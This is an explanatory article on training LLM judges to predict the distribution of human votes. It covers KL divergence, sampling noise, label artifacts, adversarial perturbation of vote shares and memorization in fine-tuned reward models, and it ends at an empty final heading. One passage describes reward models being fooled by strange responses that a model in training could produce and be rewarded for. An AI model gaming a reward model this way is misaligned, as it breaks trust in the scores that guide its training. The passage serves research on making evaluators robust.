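# Adversarial Training of LLM Evaluators on Noisy Human Preference Distributions

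## What LLM evaluators are and what they are trained to match

An LLM evaluator, or LLM judge, is a large language model that scores or compares texts in place of a human rater. Developers use them because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026), in *Human-Residual Steering*, list response quality, helpfulness, safety and relevance among the things judges now assess. Besides ranking models, judges can help train them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) mentions learning from AI feedback, where a judge's preferences replace human ones as the training signal for another model. Liu, James and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeMoE*, add that judges' verdicts also inform deployment decisions, and warn that a judge's errors can carry directly into anything that relies on its scores.

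The task comes in a few forms. In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one response and returns a number. In a sample prompt from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the judge must reason step by step and then give an integer from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two responses to the same instruction and picks one. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes this as a function from an instruction and two responses to a choice between them. Many datasets also allow a tie. In classification, the judge picks a label. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proposed training judges against altered human votes, used all three forms: ratings of news summaries from 1 to 5, comparisons of chatbot answers (A, tie or B), and sentence pairs where the judge decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does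 neither. In each case the answer comes from a short fixed list, so every possible answer can be given a probability.

People often disagree about these answers. Lyu and colleagues report that expert raters of the summaries in SummEval, the dataset behind the 1-to-5 ratings, reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.413 in their first round. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The usual practice is still to train the judge to produce only the majority label, the category with the most votes, so an item that split three to two gives the same training signal as one that went five to nothing. The alternative is to train the judge to predict how the votes divide, using a soft label that turns each category's share of the votes into a probability.

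### Reading a distribution from a judge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. To get a distribution over verdicts, one goes to the position where the verdict would appear, takes the logits of the tokens that stand for the allowed answers, and ignores the rest. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. With $z_k$ for the logit of answer $k$,

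$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose a judge compares responses A and B, and its logits are 3.95 for A, 2.69 for a tie and 2.00 for B. The exponentials are about 51.9, 14.7 and 7.4. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, but the printed verdict would be only "A".

A verdict can be spelled several ways, so *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express it before normalizing. Commercial interfaces often return probabilities for only the few most likely tokens. Chen and colleagues kept the top five because of such a limit at OpenAI, and report that the probabilities of lower-ranked tokens were negligible, often under one in a million. Some interfaces return no probabilities. For those models, *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) sampled ten answers and used their frequencies.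 This is a workable substitute, but ten samples can only give probabilities in steps of a tenth, and they add sampling noise. Repeated sampling also suits judges that reason at length before giving a verdict. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* uses the full distribution of repeated verdicts, including ties, because a majority vote would treat a narrow split like a strong consensus.

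Another option is to ask the model what share of annotators would choose each label. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, compared this with counting ten sampled answers. On randomly chosen items, the stated shares were closer to the human split in 92.5% of comparisons, but better at identifying the majority label in only 28.3%. The comparison is a little unfair to sampling because the sampling prompt asked for the *most likely* human label, which would tend to hide disagreement. It also doesn't show how the stated shares would compare with token probabilities.

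Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether the distribution is more useful than the printed verdict by comparing its mean with its mode, the single most likely answer. The mean did consistently better across their evaluation settings. One possible reason is that the mean can rank two responses that the mode leaves tied. For example, a judge might put probabilities of 0.40 on a score of 3, 0.45 on 4 and 0.15 on 5 for one response, and all its probability on 4 for another. Both get a printed 4, but their means are 3.75 and 4.00.

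Liu and colleagues found the same advantage in most of their runs, and they give the standard statistical reason for it. If the judge's distribution matches the human one, its mean is the guess with the smallest expected squared error, while its mode is the best guess only when the aim is to hit the exact category. However, Wang and colleagues also found that the distributions of untrained judges match human ones only weakly. The mean can evidently improve a ranking even when the judge's probabilities are poor estimates of how people would vote, but a judge that is supposed to predict the vote must be trained to do so.

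Wang and colleagues found that chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, can narrow the distribution, often with worse results. But *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* argues that reasoning improves pairwise judging. Ni and colleagues studied how well models predict disagreement among annotators, and their results were mixed. On items where annotators were sharply split, chain-of-thought helped ordinary chat models in 70% of comparisons, but "reasoning" models, which developers train by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, beat their chat counterparts in only 18%. Ni and colleagues told their models to think about possible disagreement and did not read token probabilities, so their results don't directly contradict those of Wang and colleagues. The effect probably depends on what the model reasons about.

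### Votes, population and prediction

Suppose five annotators judge the same comparison of A and B. Three prefer A, one calls it a tie and one prefers B.

The shares of these votes are the empirical distribution, $p = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2)$, in the order A, tie, B. The underlying distribution $p^*$ is the shares that the whole target population of annotators would give. Nobody observes $p^*$, but suppose it is $(0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$. Five votes can only produce multiples of 0.2, so no five voters could have made $p$ equal $p^*$. The third distribution is the judge's predicted distribution $q$, which was $(0.7, 0.2, 0.1)$ in the example with the logits.

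Training needs a number for how badly $q$ fits a target. Chen and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for the target $p$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

For the example this gives

$$0.6 \ln\frac{0.6}{0.7} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.2} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.1} \approx -0.0925 + 0 + 0.1386 = 0.0461.$$

The divergence is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It isn't symmetric, and swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.039. It becomes infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a category that received a vote, which can happen when a label is missing from an interface's short list of tokens and its probability is treated as zero.

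Cross-entropy is a close relative. It is the average negative log-probability that $q$ assigns to outcomes from the target:

$$H(p, q) = -\sum_i p_i \ln q_i = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q).$$

Here $H(p)$ is the entropy of the target, which measures how evenly the votes are spread. In the example, the cross-entropy is 0.9964 and the entropy is 0.9503, and their difference is the 0.0461 from before. When the target is fixed, its entropy is constant, so minimizing the cross-entropy gives the same $q$ as minimizing this difference. When a procedure can change the target, the entropy can change too, and the two minimizations are no longer interchangeable.

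The majority label here is A, which as a distribution is $(1, 0, 0)$. By the same formula, the judge's cross-entropy against this label is $-\ln 0.7 \approx 0.357$, and it reaches zero only if the judge gives A a probability of 1. Training on majority labels therefore rewards certainty even though two of the five annotators did not choose A.

Soft labels remove that particular pressure, but they bring in the gap between $p$ and $p^*$. Consider three possible predictions for the same item:

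| Predicted distribution $q$ (A, tie, B) | Divergence from the five votes, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$ | Divergence from the population, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \parallel q)$ |
|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0 | 0.030 |
| (0.55, 0.20, 0.25) | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) | 0.046 | 0.161 |

The first prediction matches the votes exactly, so it gets a perfect score against them. The second scores slightly worse against the votes but is about four times closer to what the population thinks. Training on the votes alone favors the first.

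### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is one possible response to a model that does well on its exact training data and badly on slight variations of it. The idea is to let each training step begin with a search for the variation that hurts the model most. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the standard formulation, for image classifiers:

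$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the parameters of the model and $L$ the loss. The formula combines two opposing calculations. The inner maximization holds the model fixed and searches for the small change $\delta$ to the image that makes the loss as large as possible, where the set $\mathcal{S}$ limits the size of the change. The outer minimization then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image, and the two steps alternate throughout training. If the final loss is low for the worst allowed change, it is low for all the others. How close training comes to this depends on the problem. Mądry and colleagues' best networks kept more than 89% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried on handwritten digits, but only 46% on small color photographs.

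In this formulation, the adversary changes the input but not the label. Most adversarial work on language-model evaluators does the same with text instead of images. For example, *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) studies reward models, which produce the numerical scores used to train another model. Its adversary is a language model trained to write responses that one reward model scores high and a second scores low. These tend to be strange, poor responses that the first model overrates, and they are then used to train a more robust reward model. The threat is practical because a model in training may well produce the same kind of text and be rewarded for it.

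The adversary in Chen and colleagues' method changes something else. The judge reads exactly the text that the annotators read, and the *human label distribution* is what moves. Leaving out a second term in their loss, the objective for one item is

$$\min_\theta \max_{p' \in \mathcal{E}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \parallel q_\theta(x)),$$

where $\mathcal{E}$, the perturbation set, contains the distributions within a chosen distance of the five-vote shares $p$. The inner step picks the member of that set which the judge currently predicts worst, and the outer step trains the judge on it. No one is attacking anything, and the annotators needn't have been careless or dishonest. The altered votes stand in for the different shares that another five people might have given. A judge trained this way may well be as easy to fool with odd text as any other, because the procedure never shows it any.

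The hope is that a judge that performs well against every target near $p$ will also perform well against $p^*$, if $p^*$ is nearby. In the final version of *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say the adversarial step is meant to align the judge with the true distribution $p^*$, of which the votes are only a noisy estimate. However, they measure success by the judge's divergence from $p$, computed on the votes for test items.

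With enough fresh votes, that measure can show which of two judges is closer to the population. Cross-entropy is linear in its target, so if the test annotators are a random sample of the population and the judge has never seen their votes, its average cross-entropy against those votes equals, in expectation, its average cross-entropy against $p^*$. The divergence differs from this only by an amount that is the same for every judge. The argument fails if the annotators all come from one unrepresentative pool, and with few test items the comparison may be too noisy to settle much. This leaves the question of whether training against altered votes brings $q$ closer to $p^*$ or only to $p$.

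## How far a few annotators' votes stray from the underlying distribution

The gap between $p$ and $p^*$ depends on how many people vote and how divided the population is. Suppose an item's $N$ annotators are a random sample of the target population and vote independently. Each vote then falls in category $k$ with probability $p^*_k$, and the counts $n_1, \dots, n_K$ follow a multinomial distribution, which extends coin tossing to more than two outcomes:

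$$P(n_1, \dots, n_K) = \frac{N!}{n_1! \cdots n_K!} \prod_{k} (p^*_k)^{n_k}.$$

Each empirical share $p_k = n_k / N$ is right on average, because its expected value is $p^*_k$. In any one sample it can be well off, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{p^*_k (1 - p^*_k)}{N}.$$

To get one number for the whole item, take the squared straight-line distance between $p$ and $p^*$ and average it over all the samples that could have turned up. This is just the sum of the variances:

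$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert p - p^* \rVert^2 = \sum_k \frac{p^*_k (1 - p^*_k)}{N} = \frac{1 - \sum_k (p^*_k)^2}{N}.$$

The numerator is zero when everyone agrees and grows as the population divides more evenly. A few votes therefore give the least accurate estimates for contested items, where a soft label has the most to add. Because the formula gives a squared distance, halving the typical distance takes four times as many votes.

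### Five votes and a hundred votes

For an item on which most people agree, with $p^* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, the squares add up to 0.66, so the expected squared distance with five votes is $0.34/5 = 0.068$. Its square root, the root-mean-square distance, is about 0.26. For comparison, a unanimous vote and a four-to-one vote are 0.28 apart. The leading category wins outright in 94% of samples. Although a tenth of the population chooses each of the other two categories, each gets no votes in 59% of samples.

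For a more divided item, with $p^* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the root-mean-square distance rises to 0.35 and the winner becomes uncertain. The most probable category needs at least three of the five votes to win outright, because if it gets two, the other three votes must give some rival two or more. It gets three or more exactly 50% of the time, ties for first 22.5% of the time, and is behind the remaining 27.5%. A majority label from five people is therefore weak evidence of the most probable category for an item like this.

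| Underlying distribution | Votes | Root-mean-square distance | True leader wins outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 5 | 0.26 | 94% |
| (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 100 | 0.06 | over 99.9% |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 5 | 0.35 | 50% |
| (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 100 | 0.08 | about 99% |

Going from five votes to a hundred cuts the distance by a factor of $\sqrt{20}$, or about 4.5.

Small samples also tend to look more unanimous than the population they come from, even though each share is right on average. The entropy of $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ is 0.64 nats, but samples of five votes drawn from it have an average entropy of 0.43, and a third of them are unanimous. For $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, the entropy is 1.03 and the average sample entropy is 0.79. A soft label from five votes is thus too confident on average, though much less so than a majority label.

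### How many votes the datasets hold

Five votes is fairly generous for a real dataset. SNLI and MNLI are the standard datasets for the sentence-pair task, natural language inference. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) built SNLI by showing workers an image caption and asking them to write one sentence for each of the three labels. About a tenth of the 570,152 pairs then got four more labels each from other people. The rest have only the label that the writer wrote the sentence to fit. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) built MNLI the same way with ten kinds of text, and collected five labels for each development and test pair but only one for each of the 392,702 training pairs.

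The datasets that judges more often learn from have no more ratings per item. Lyu and colleagues list three expert ratings per summary in SummEval, an average of 3.4 raters per response in the helpfulness dataset HelpSteer2, and three per pair in the coding part of its successor, HelpSteer3. With three votes, the typical distance for the divided item above would be 0.45. Large panels exist mainly in datasets built to study disagreement, such as DICES-990 and ChaosNLI. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports about 70 annotators per item for DICES-990, which covers content safety. ChaosNLI has 100.

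| Dataset | What people judge | Votes per item |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 1 for most pairs, 5 for about a tenth |
| MNLI | Relation between two sentences | 1 in training, 5 in development and test |
| SummEval | Quality of a news summary | 3 experts, plus 5 crowd workers |
| HelpSteer2 | Helpfulness of a response | 3.4 on average |
| HelpSteer3, code | Preference between two responses | 3 |
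| DICES-990 | Content safety | about 70 |
| ChaosNLI | Sentence relations and likely explanations | 100 |

### What a hundred votes changed

ChaosNLI gives the most direct check on small samples because it adds 100 new votes each to items that already had a few. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) relabeled 1,514 items from the SNLI development set and 1,599 from the MNLI development set, choosing only items on which exactly three of the five original labels agreed. They also relabeled the whole αNLI development set (1,532 items with one original label each), in which people choose which of two events better explains how one situation led to another.

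The new majority differed from the old one on 24.97% of the SNLI items, 31.77% of the MNLI items and 10.64% of the αNLI items. The SNLI and MNLI rates apply only to the items with narrow majorities that Nie and colleagues selected. The changed items make up 3.78% of the full SNLI development set and 5.08% of the MNLI one, each of which has about 10,000 items. These two percentages are lower bounds, since nobody relabeled the items on which four or five people had agreed, and a few of those majorities would presumably have changed too.

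The multinomial model gives a rough estimate of the rates that sampling error alone would produce. If $p^* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ and a category gets exactly three of five votes, it is not the most probable category 37% of the time. For $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ the figure is 7%. The observed rates lie between the two, so sampling error could account for most of the changes if many of the selected items were quite divided.

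Chance probably doesn't account for every gap between a few annotators' votes and the underlying distribution. In one SNLI item, the first sentence describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the second says she is listening to music. Three of the original five labels were "entailment" (the first sentence implies the second) and two were "neutral". Of the 100 new votes, 93 were neutral. If 7% of people favor entailment, the chance that three of five random voters choose it is about 0.3%. But one of the five labels came from the person who wrote the second sentence. If that person meant to write an implied sentence, only two of the other four voters needed to agree, and the chance rises to 2.5%. The writer's label isn't a random draw from the population, so counting it as a fifth vote makes the soft label less accurate.

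The annotators also differed. Nie and colleagues used more than 1,600 people for each set, all of whom had passed a test and a training phase, whereas SNLI and MNLI had their own workers and checks. Some of the changes may therefore reflect who voted rather than how many people voted.

### Why disagreement is not noise

Another SNLI item had the same original vote as the headphones item, three for entailment and two for neutral. It describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and asks whether that person is "falling to safety". The 100 new votes split 50 to 50. The same five-vote split therefore came from near agreement on neutral in one case and an even division in the other. For the headphones item, the original vote was far off. For the parachute item, people read the sentence differently, and a judge ought to reproduce that disagreement.

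Noise here means the difference $p - p^*$, which shrinks under random sampling as $N$ grows, while disagreement is the spread of $p^*$, which more votes do not reduce. If disagreement were only noise, a second group of people would not reproduce its pattern from item to item. Nie and colleagues tested this by collecting another 100 votes from different people on 200 randomly chosen items from each set. The KL divergence between the two panels averaged about 0.04 on both the SNLI and MNLI items, compared with 0.55 and 0.36, respectively, for a prediction that gives every label an equal share. The second panel's majority matched the first panel's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, but matched the original label on only 77.5% and 66%. The 100-vote majorities are evidently much more repeatable than the original ones, though on the MNLI items even 100 votes leave some doubt about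 the winner.

Nie and colleagues report that Ellie Pavlick and Tom Kwiatkowski had already found reproducible disagreement in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (2019), where 50 people rated each inference on a graded scale, giving about 19,840 ratings in total. Kohli cites Barbara Plank (2022), among others, for the more general argument that variation in human labels carries information and should not be treated as an error to remove. On this view, a good judge preserves real disagreement. A procedure that pushed every prediction toward certainty would remove that disagreement along with the sampling noise, and so would get the parachute example wrong.

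Unanimous votes can hide disagreement too. In a pilot study, Nie and colleagues collected 50 new labels for each of 100 SNLI items on which all five original annotators had agreed. The average entropy of the new labels was nearly 40% of that for the items selected for narrow majorities. About 58% of the validated pairs in both SNLI and MNLI are unanimous, so this affects a large part of the data.

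### Errors that more votes do not remove

Chen and colleagues want their method to guard against "artifacts" in the votes as well as sampling noise. The multinomial model describes only sampling noise. It assumes that the votes are independent, sincere and drawn from the right population, and any of these assumptions can fail.

Carelessness is the simplest failure. Bowman and colleagues found random guessing in an early batch of labels for SNLI, deleted it, and then restricted the work to about 30 trusted people. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of votes are random guesses among $K$ categories, the shares converge on

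$$(1 - \epsilon)\,p^* + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

in each category, and not on $p^*$. With three categories and one guess in ten votes, $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ turns into about $(0.75, 0.12, 0.12)$ however many people take part. Guessing thus makes people look more divided than they are, whereas small samples make them look less so.

Researchers usually detect careless annotators by checking whether they agree with each other, but this doesn't work where honest people disagree. Nie and colleagues instead mixed in test items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had chosen the same label. These made up about a tenth of each person's work, and anyone who scored below 75% on them, or gave four wrong answers in a row, could not continue. Accuracy on the test items leveled off at about 92%, so annotators still made some mistakes. This check penalizes errors on clear items but not minority views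 on unclear ones.

Each summary in SummEval has three ratings from experts and five from crowd workers, but Lyu and colleagues found that in 807 of the 1,600 records the five crowd ratings are identical copies. A soft label built from five copies shows complete agreement but contains at most one person's opinion. *SummEval* (2020), the paper that introduced the dataset, reported higher agreement among the crowd workers (0.49) than among the experts in their first round (0.41), and almost no correlation between the two groups' average scores. The copies may well have inflated the crowd's agreement. Lyu and colleagues use only the experts' ratings.

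Copying is an extreme form of dependence between votes. If every pair of votes has a correlation $\rho$, the factor $1/N$ in the variance becomes

$$\frac{1}{N} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)\rho.$$

Five votes are equivalent to one independent vote when $\rho = 1$ and to about 3.6 when $\rho = 0.1$, where even a million votes are equivalent to no more than ten. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) apply similar reasoning to panels of LLM judges, a possible substitute for extra annotators. They had 32 models label ChaosNLI items and compared the distribution of the models' labels with the human distribution. The squared error matched what the multinomial formula predicts for 2.3 human votes on the MNLI items, 3.75 on the SNLI items and 3.4 on αNLI. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar models raises these figures only to 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7. On these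 tasks, a panel of such models therefore estimates the human distribution less accurately than five randomly chosen people would.

An unrepresentative panel is harder to notice, because its votes can be independent, careful and consistent. Suppose the target population has $p^* = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$, but the annotators come from a group whose own distribution is $(0.6, 0.25, 0.15)$. The expected squared distance from $p^*$ is the sampling variance within that group plus the squared distance between the two distributions, which is 0.015. With five votes, the variance is 0.111, so the difference between the distributions adds little. With 100 votes, the variance falls to about 0.006, and most of the error comes from that difference.

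Such a mismatch may be impossible to check after the fact. MNLI's labels came from 387 workers, and Williams and colleagues had no demographic information about them. It can also be unclear which population is the right one. SummEval used both experts and crowd workers, so a developer has to decide which group's judgments the evaluator should predict.

### Questions with several defensible answers

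Even a large and representative panel can't tell a developer what they need to know if the question doesn't ask for it. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies items for which a single rater finds more than one answer reasonable. For example, a comment may be toxic on one reading of the instructions and harmless on another. Most rating tasks still force the rater to pick one answer, so the record omits the other answers the rater found reasonable.

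Suppose 20% of raters think only "toxic" is reasonable, 50% think only "not toxic" is, and 30% would accept either. If the last group splits evenly when forced to choose, the votes come out 35% to 65%. But the first and last groups, 50% of raters in total, consider "toxic" reasonable, and a developer who wants to filter out anything arguably toxic needs that number. The same 35–65 vote could also come from a population in which every rater accepts only one answer. Guerdan and colleagues prove that under their model, forced choices determine what raters find reasonable only if the task is fully specified, that is, the options and instructions tell raters what to do when several answers fit. Otherwise, infinitely many patterns of opinion are consistent with the same votes. The problem is with $p^*$ itself, so it would remain even if every member of the population voted.

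To test how much this matters in practice, the researchers used nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 rating tasks. They asked the judges both for a single answer and for all the answers that could reasonably apply. The human data contained only single answers, so the researchers simulated which other answers people would have accepted by varying the probability that someone who picked the negative answer (such as "not toxic") would also have accepted the positive one. They then selected the best judge by each of various measures of agreement with people, and tested the selected judges on filtering content and estimating how common a property is. Judges selected by the standard forced-choice measures did as much as 31% worse than judges selected by comparing all the acceptable answers.

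That is a worst case based on simulated human opinions, so it doesn't show how badly selection usually goes. An earlier version of the experiments, with eight models, gave more encouraging results for distributions. Among the forced-choice measures, KL divergence from the human votes to the judge's prediction, the direction Chen and colleagues use, was best at selecting judges. It did nearly as well as the comparison of all acceptable answers until the simulated probability reached about 0.2 to 0.3.

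Guerdan and colleagues recommend improving the question where possible, for example by adding a "maybe" or "tie" option and saying exactly when to use it. For existing data, they suggest asking people for both kinds of answer on a small subset. In their experiments, 100 paired ratings were enough to recover most of the benefit.

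## When noisy votes lead to overfitting

Chen and colleagues justify adversarial training by claiming that a judge aligned directly with the empirical distribution will overfit "sampling noise or artifacts" and match the underlying distribution less well. This doesn't follow from the noise alone. Random errors in the votes push a judge in different directions on different items, so over enough items they should mostly cancel. They do harm only if the judge learns the errors in the votes on particular items, and how often that happens has to be measured.

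### What noise does to the measured divergence

Take one item, and a prediction $q$ that someone fixed without seeing that item's votes. By definition,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q) = -H(p) - \sum_i p_i \ln q_i.$$

Now average over all the samples of votes that could have turned up. Each $p_i$ averages to $p^*_i$, and $\ln q_i$ is a constant because $q$ doesn't depend on the votes. The sum therefore averages to the cross-entropy between $p^*$ and $q$, which equals $H(p^*) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \parallel q)$, and so

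$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \parallel q) + H(p^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(p)\right].$$

The last two terms together are the noise term, which measures how much more unanimous small samples look than the population. Because this term does not contain $q$, the prediction with the lowest expected divergence from the votes is still $p^*$, as it would be if the whole population had voted.

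For $p^* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ and five votes, the noise term is about 0.21 nats, the gap between the two entropies given earlier (0.64 and 0.43). An evaluator that predicted exactly $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ would still have an average measured divergence of 0.21 on items like this. As a rule of thumb, the noise term is about $(K-1)/(2N)$ for $K$ categories and $N$ votes, as long as no category is very rare. With three categories, that gives 0.2 for five votes and 0.01 for a hundred.

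The noise term is the same for every evaluator, so differences in score are still right on average, but percentage differences look smaller than they are. If the true divergences are 0.02 and 0.04, the measured ones average about 0.23 and 0.25, and an evaluator with half the error of another appears only 8% better.

An experiment by Kohli happens to show this cancellation. Classifiers trained on 80 of the 100 ChaosNLI votes per item and scored against the other 20 had a divergence of 0.171, compared with 0.136 for classifiers trained and scored on all 100. By the rule of thumb, having fewer test votes should raise divergence by about 0.04. The lead over the best rival method barely changed, from 0.039 to 0.041.

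KL divergence behaves this way because the logarithmic score behind it is a *proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Some other distances between distributions lack this property. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (2025), an entry in a shared task on learning from disagreement that involved predicting four annotators' ratings on an 11-point scale, warns that the Wasserstein distance may unfairly penalize smooth and plausible predictions when votes are few. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into another. For example, suppose 90% of people would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question. The share of "yes" among five voters differs from a correct forecast of 90% by 0.118 on average, but from a forecast of 100% by only 0.100, so the overconfident forecast gets the better average score.

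### How a model comes to depend on accidental votes

The identity assumes that $q$ doesn't depend on the item's votes. For items in the training set this assumption can fail, and the formula then needs another term:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)\right] = \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p^* \parallel q)\right] + H(p^*) - \mathbb{E}\left[H(p)\right] - \sum_i \mathrm{Cov}(p_i, \ln q_i).$$

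The covariance is positive when the model gives more probability to the categories that happened to get extra votes. A positive covariance lowers the training loss without bringing $q$ any closer to $p^*$.

Suppose a thousand training items all have $p^* = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, with five votes each. A model that cannot tell them apart must give them all the same prediction. Its best choice is the average of all 5,000 votes, which will typically be within a percentage point of $p^*$. But a model with enough parameters to recognize each item can get a lower training loss by learning each item's votes. About a third of the items will have five votes for the first category. If the model moves its prediction for these from $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$ to $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$, its loss on them falls from 0.22 to 0.11, while its divergence from the population rises from zero to 0.04.

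During the first epoch (a complete pass through the training data), the model makes its prediction for each item before training on that item's votes, so the original identity still holds. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on those votes, so the covariance can grow.

Even then, a judge is meant to grade new items. Learning that one item got five votes for A hurts a judge's grading only to the extent that it changes predictions on other items, for example by making the judge too confident about similar texts.

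In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) isolated the effect of repeating noisy labels when training an image classifier. They used CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labeled by many people choosing among ten options. They gave each training photograph one label drawn at random from its human distribution. When they drew new labels every epoch, the cross-entropy against the human distributions was 0.503 on test photographs. It rose to 0.546 when they kept each draw for five epochs, 0.605 for ten and 0.669 for fifty. The labels were equally accurate on average in all four conditions, so the worse fit came from training repeatedly on the same random draws.

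They also trained on soft labels made from five votes per photograph, which gave a loss of 0.586, compared with 0.510 for the full distributions. The size of this gap is uncertain, because the loss did not fall steadily as votes were added (0.539 with 25 votes, 0.563 with 50). In any case, the classifier started from random parameters and trained for 200 epochs, whereas Chen and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained language models for two.

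### Memorization in fine-tuned language models

The most direct evidence about language models comes from reward models, which are closely related to judges. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) used two human preference datasets in which each label comes from the user who had the conversation. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model 25 times on different subsets of each dataset. For each pair of responses, they then compared the probability the model gave to the preferred response when it had trained on that pair and when it had not.

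The model gave a large majority of pairs a higher probability when it had trained on them. The training loss also dropped sharply after each epoch, as one would expect if the model recognizes items it has already seen. Accuracy on held-out data was best after one epoch, at 65% on one dataset and 72% on the other, and fell to 63% and 69% after three. A model with three billion parameters memorized slightly more and did little better on unseen pairs.

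These models memorized more than accidental votes. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the best predictor of memorization was a strong human preference, and pairs with strong preferences are presumably less noisy. The models also learned to recognize which chatbot had written a response, and they had to memorize cases that broke their rule that people prefer longer answers. These are closer to what Chen and colleagues call "artifacts" than to sampling noise, and collecting more votes per pair would not remove them.

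Soft labels don't prevent overfitting. The report on *Command A* (2025), a language model from the company Cohere, describes reward models that were trained on soft labels and still memorized heavily, with a "catastrophic collapse in performance" on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere therefore trained for one epoch on about four million examples, then ran a second stage on 350,000 better ones. Its soft labels came from other reward models and from the strength of people's preferences, so the result doesn't test labels based on vote shares. The report gives no figures for the collapse.

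If fewer than half of the labels in a two-way task are flipped at random, the correct label is still the more common one, and a model that averaged over similar items would stay accurate. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) flipped 40% of the labels in a sentiment task. Accuracy fell from 94% for both models to 58% for Qwen2 (0.5 billion parameters) and 85% for Llama-2 (7 billion), so evidently neither averaged the errors away completely. However, Llama-2 scored 95% with 30% of labels flipped, slightly better than with clean labels, so single results like these vary a good deal.

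*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a milder effect. It trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 reward model on HelpSteer2 for five epochs. When half of the training labels were random, the average score on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, fell from 0.843 to 0.757. Since guessing would score about 0.5, the model kept three-quarters of its lead over chance. But RewardBench only measures whether a model ranks the better response higher, and a model can do that even when its probabilities are badly off.

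Memorization often comes late, which is why stopping training early helps. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization* (2026), small neural networks reached their best test accuracy between epochs 3 and 6 and began to memorize wrong labels around epochs 10 to 12. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) saw the same order in a small language model trained on four-digit addition with 5% wrong answers. The model first gave the correct sum for nearly all the mislabeled problems and learned the wrong answers only later. It still added new numbers almost perfectly, so its memorization was harmless.

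Human preferences don't follow an exact rule as addition does, and the share of misleading votes is usually well above 5%, so we can't assume that memorization would be as harmless in a judge. Memorization also doesn't always come late. In *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026), models trained on arithmetic learned the noisy labels before the clean ones, though they processed the whole training set at every step, which is not how people fine-tune language models.

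None of this favors going back to majority labels, which exaggerate chance patterns in a small sample. Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared soft labels with majority labels on a politeness dataset averaging 6.7 ratings per item. The loss on held-out validation data began to rise earlier with majority labels. The final divergence from the human ratings was 0.361 with soft labels and 0.430 with majority labels. They trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed text representation, which leaves less room for memorization than fine-tuning a whole model.

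### What more votes are worth

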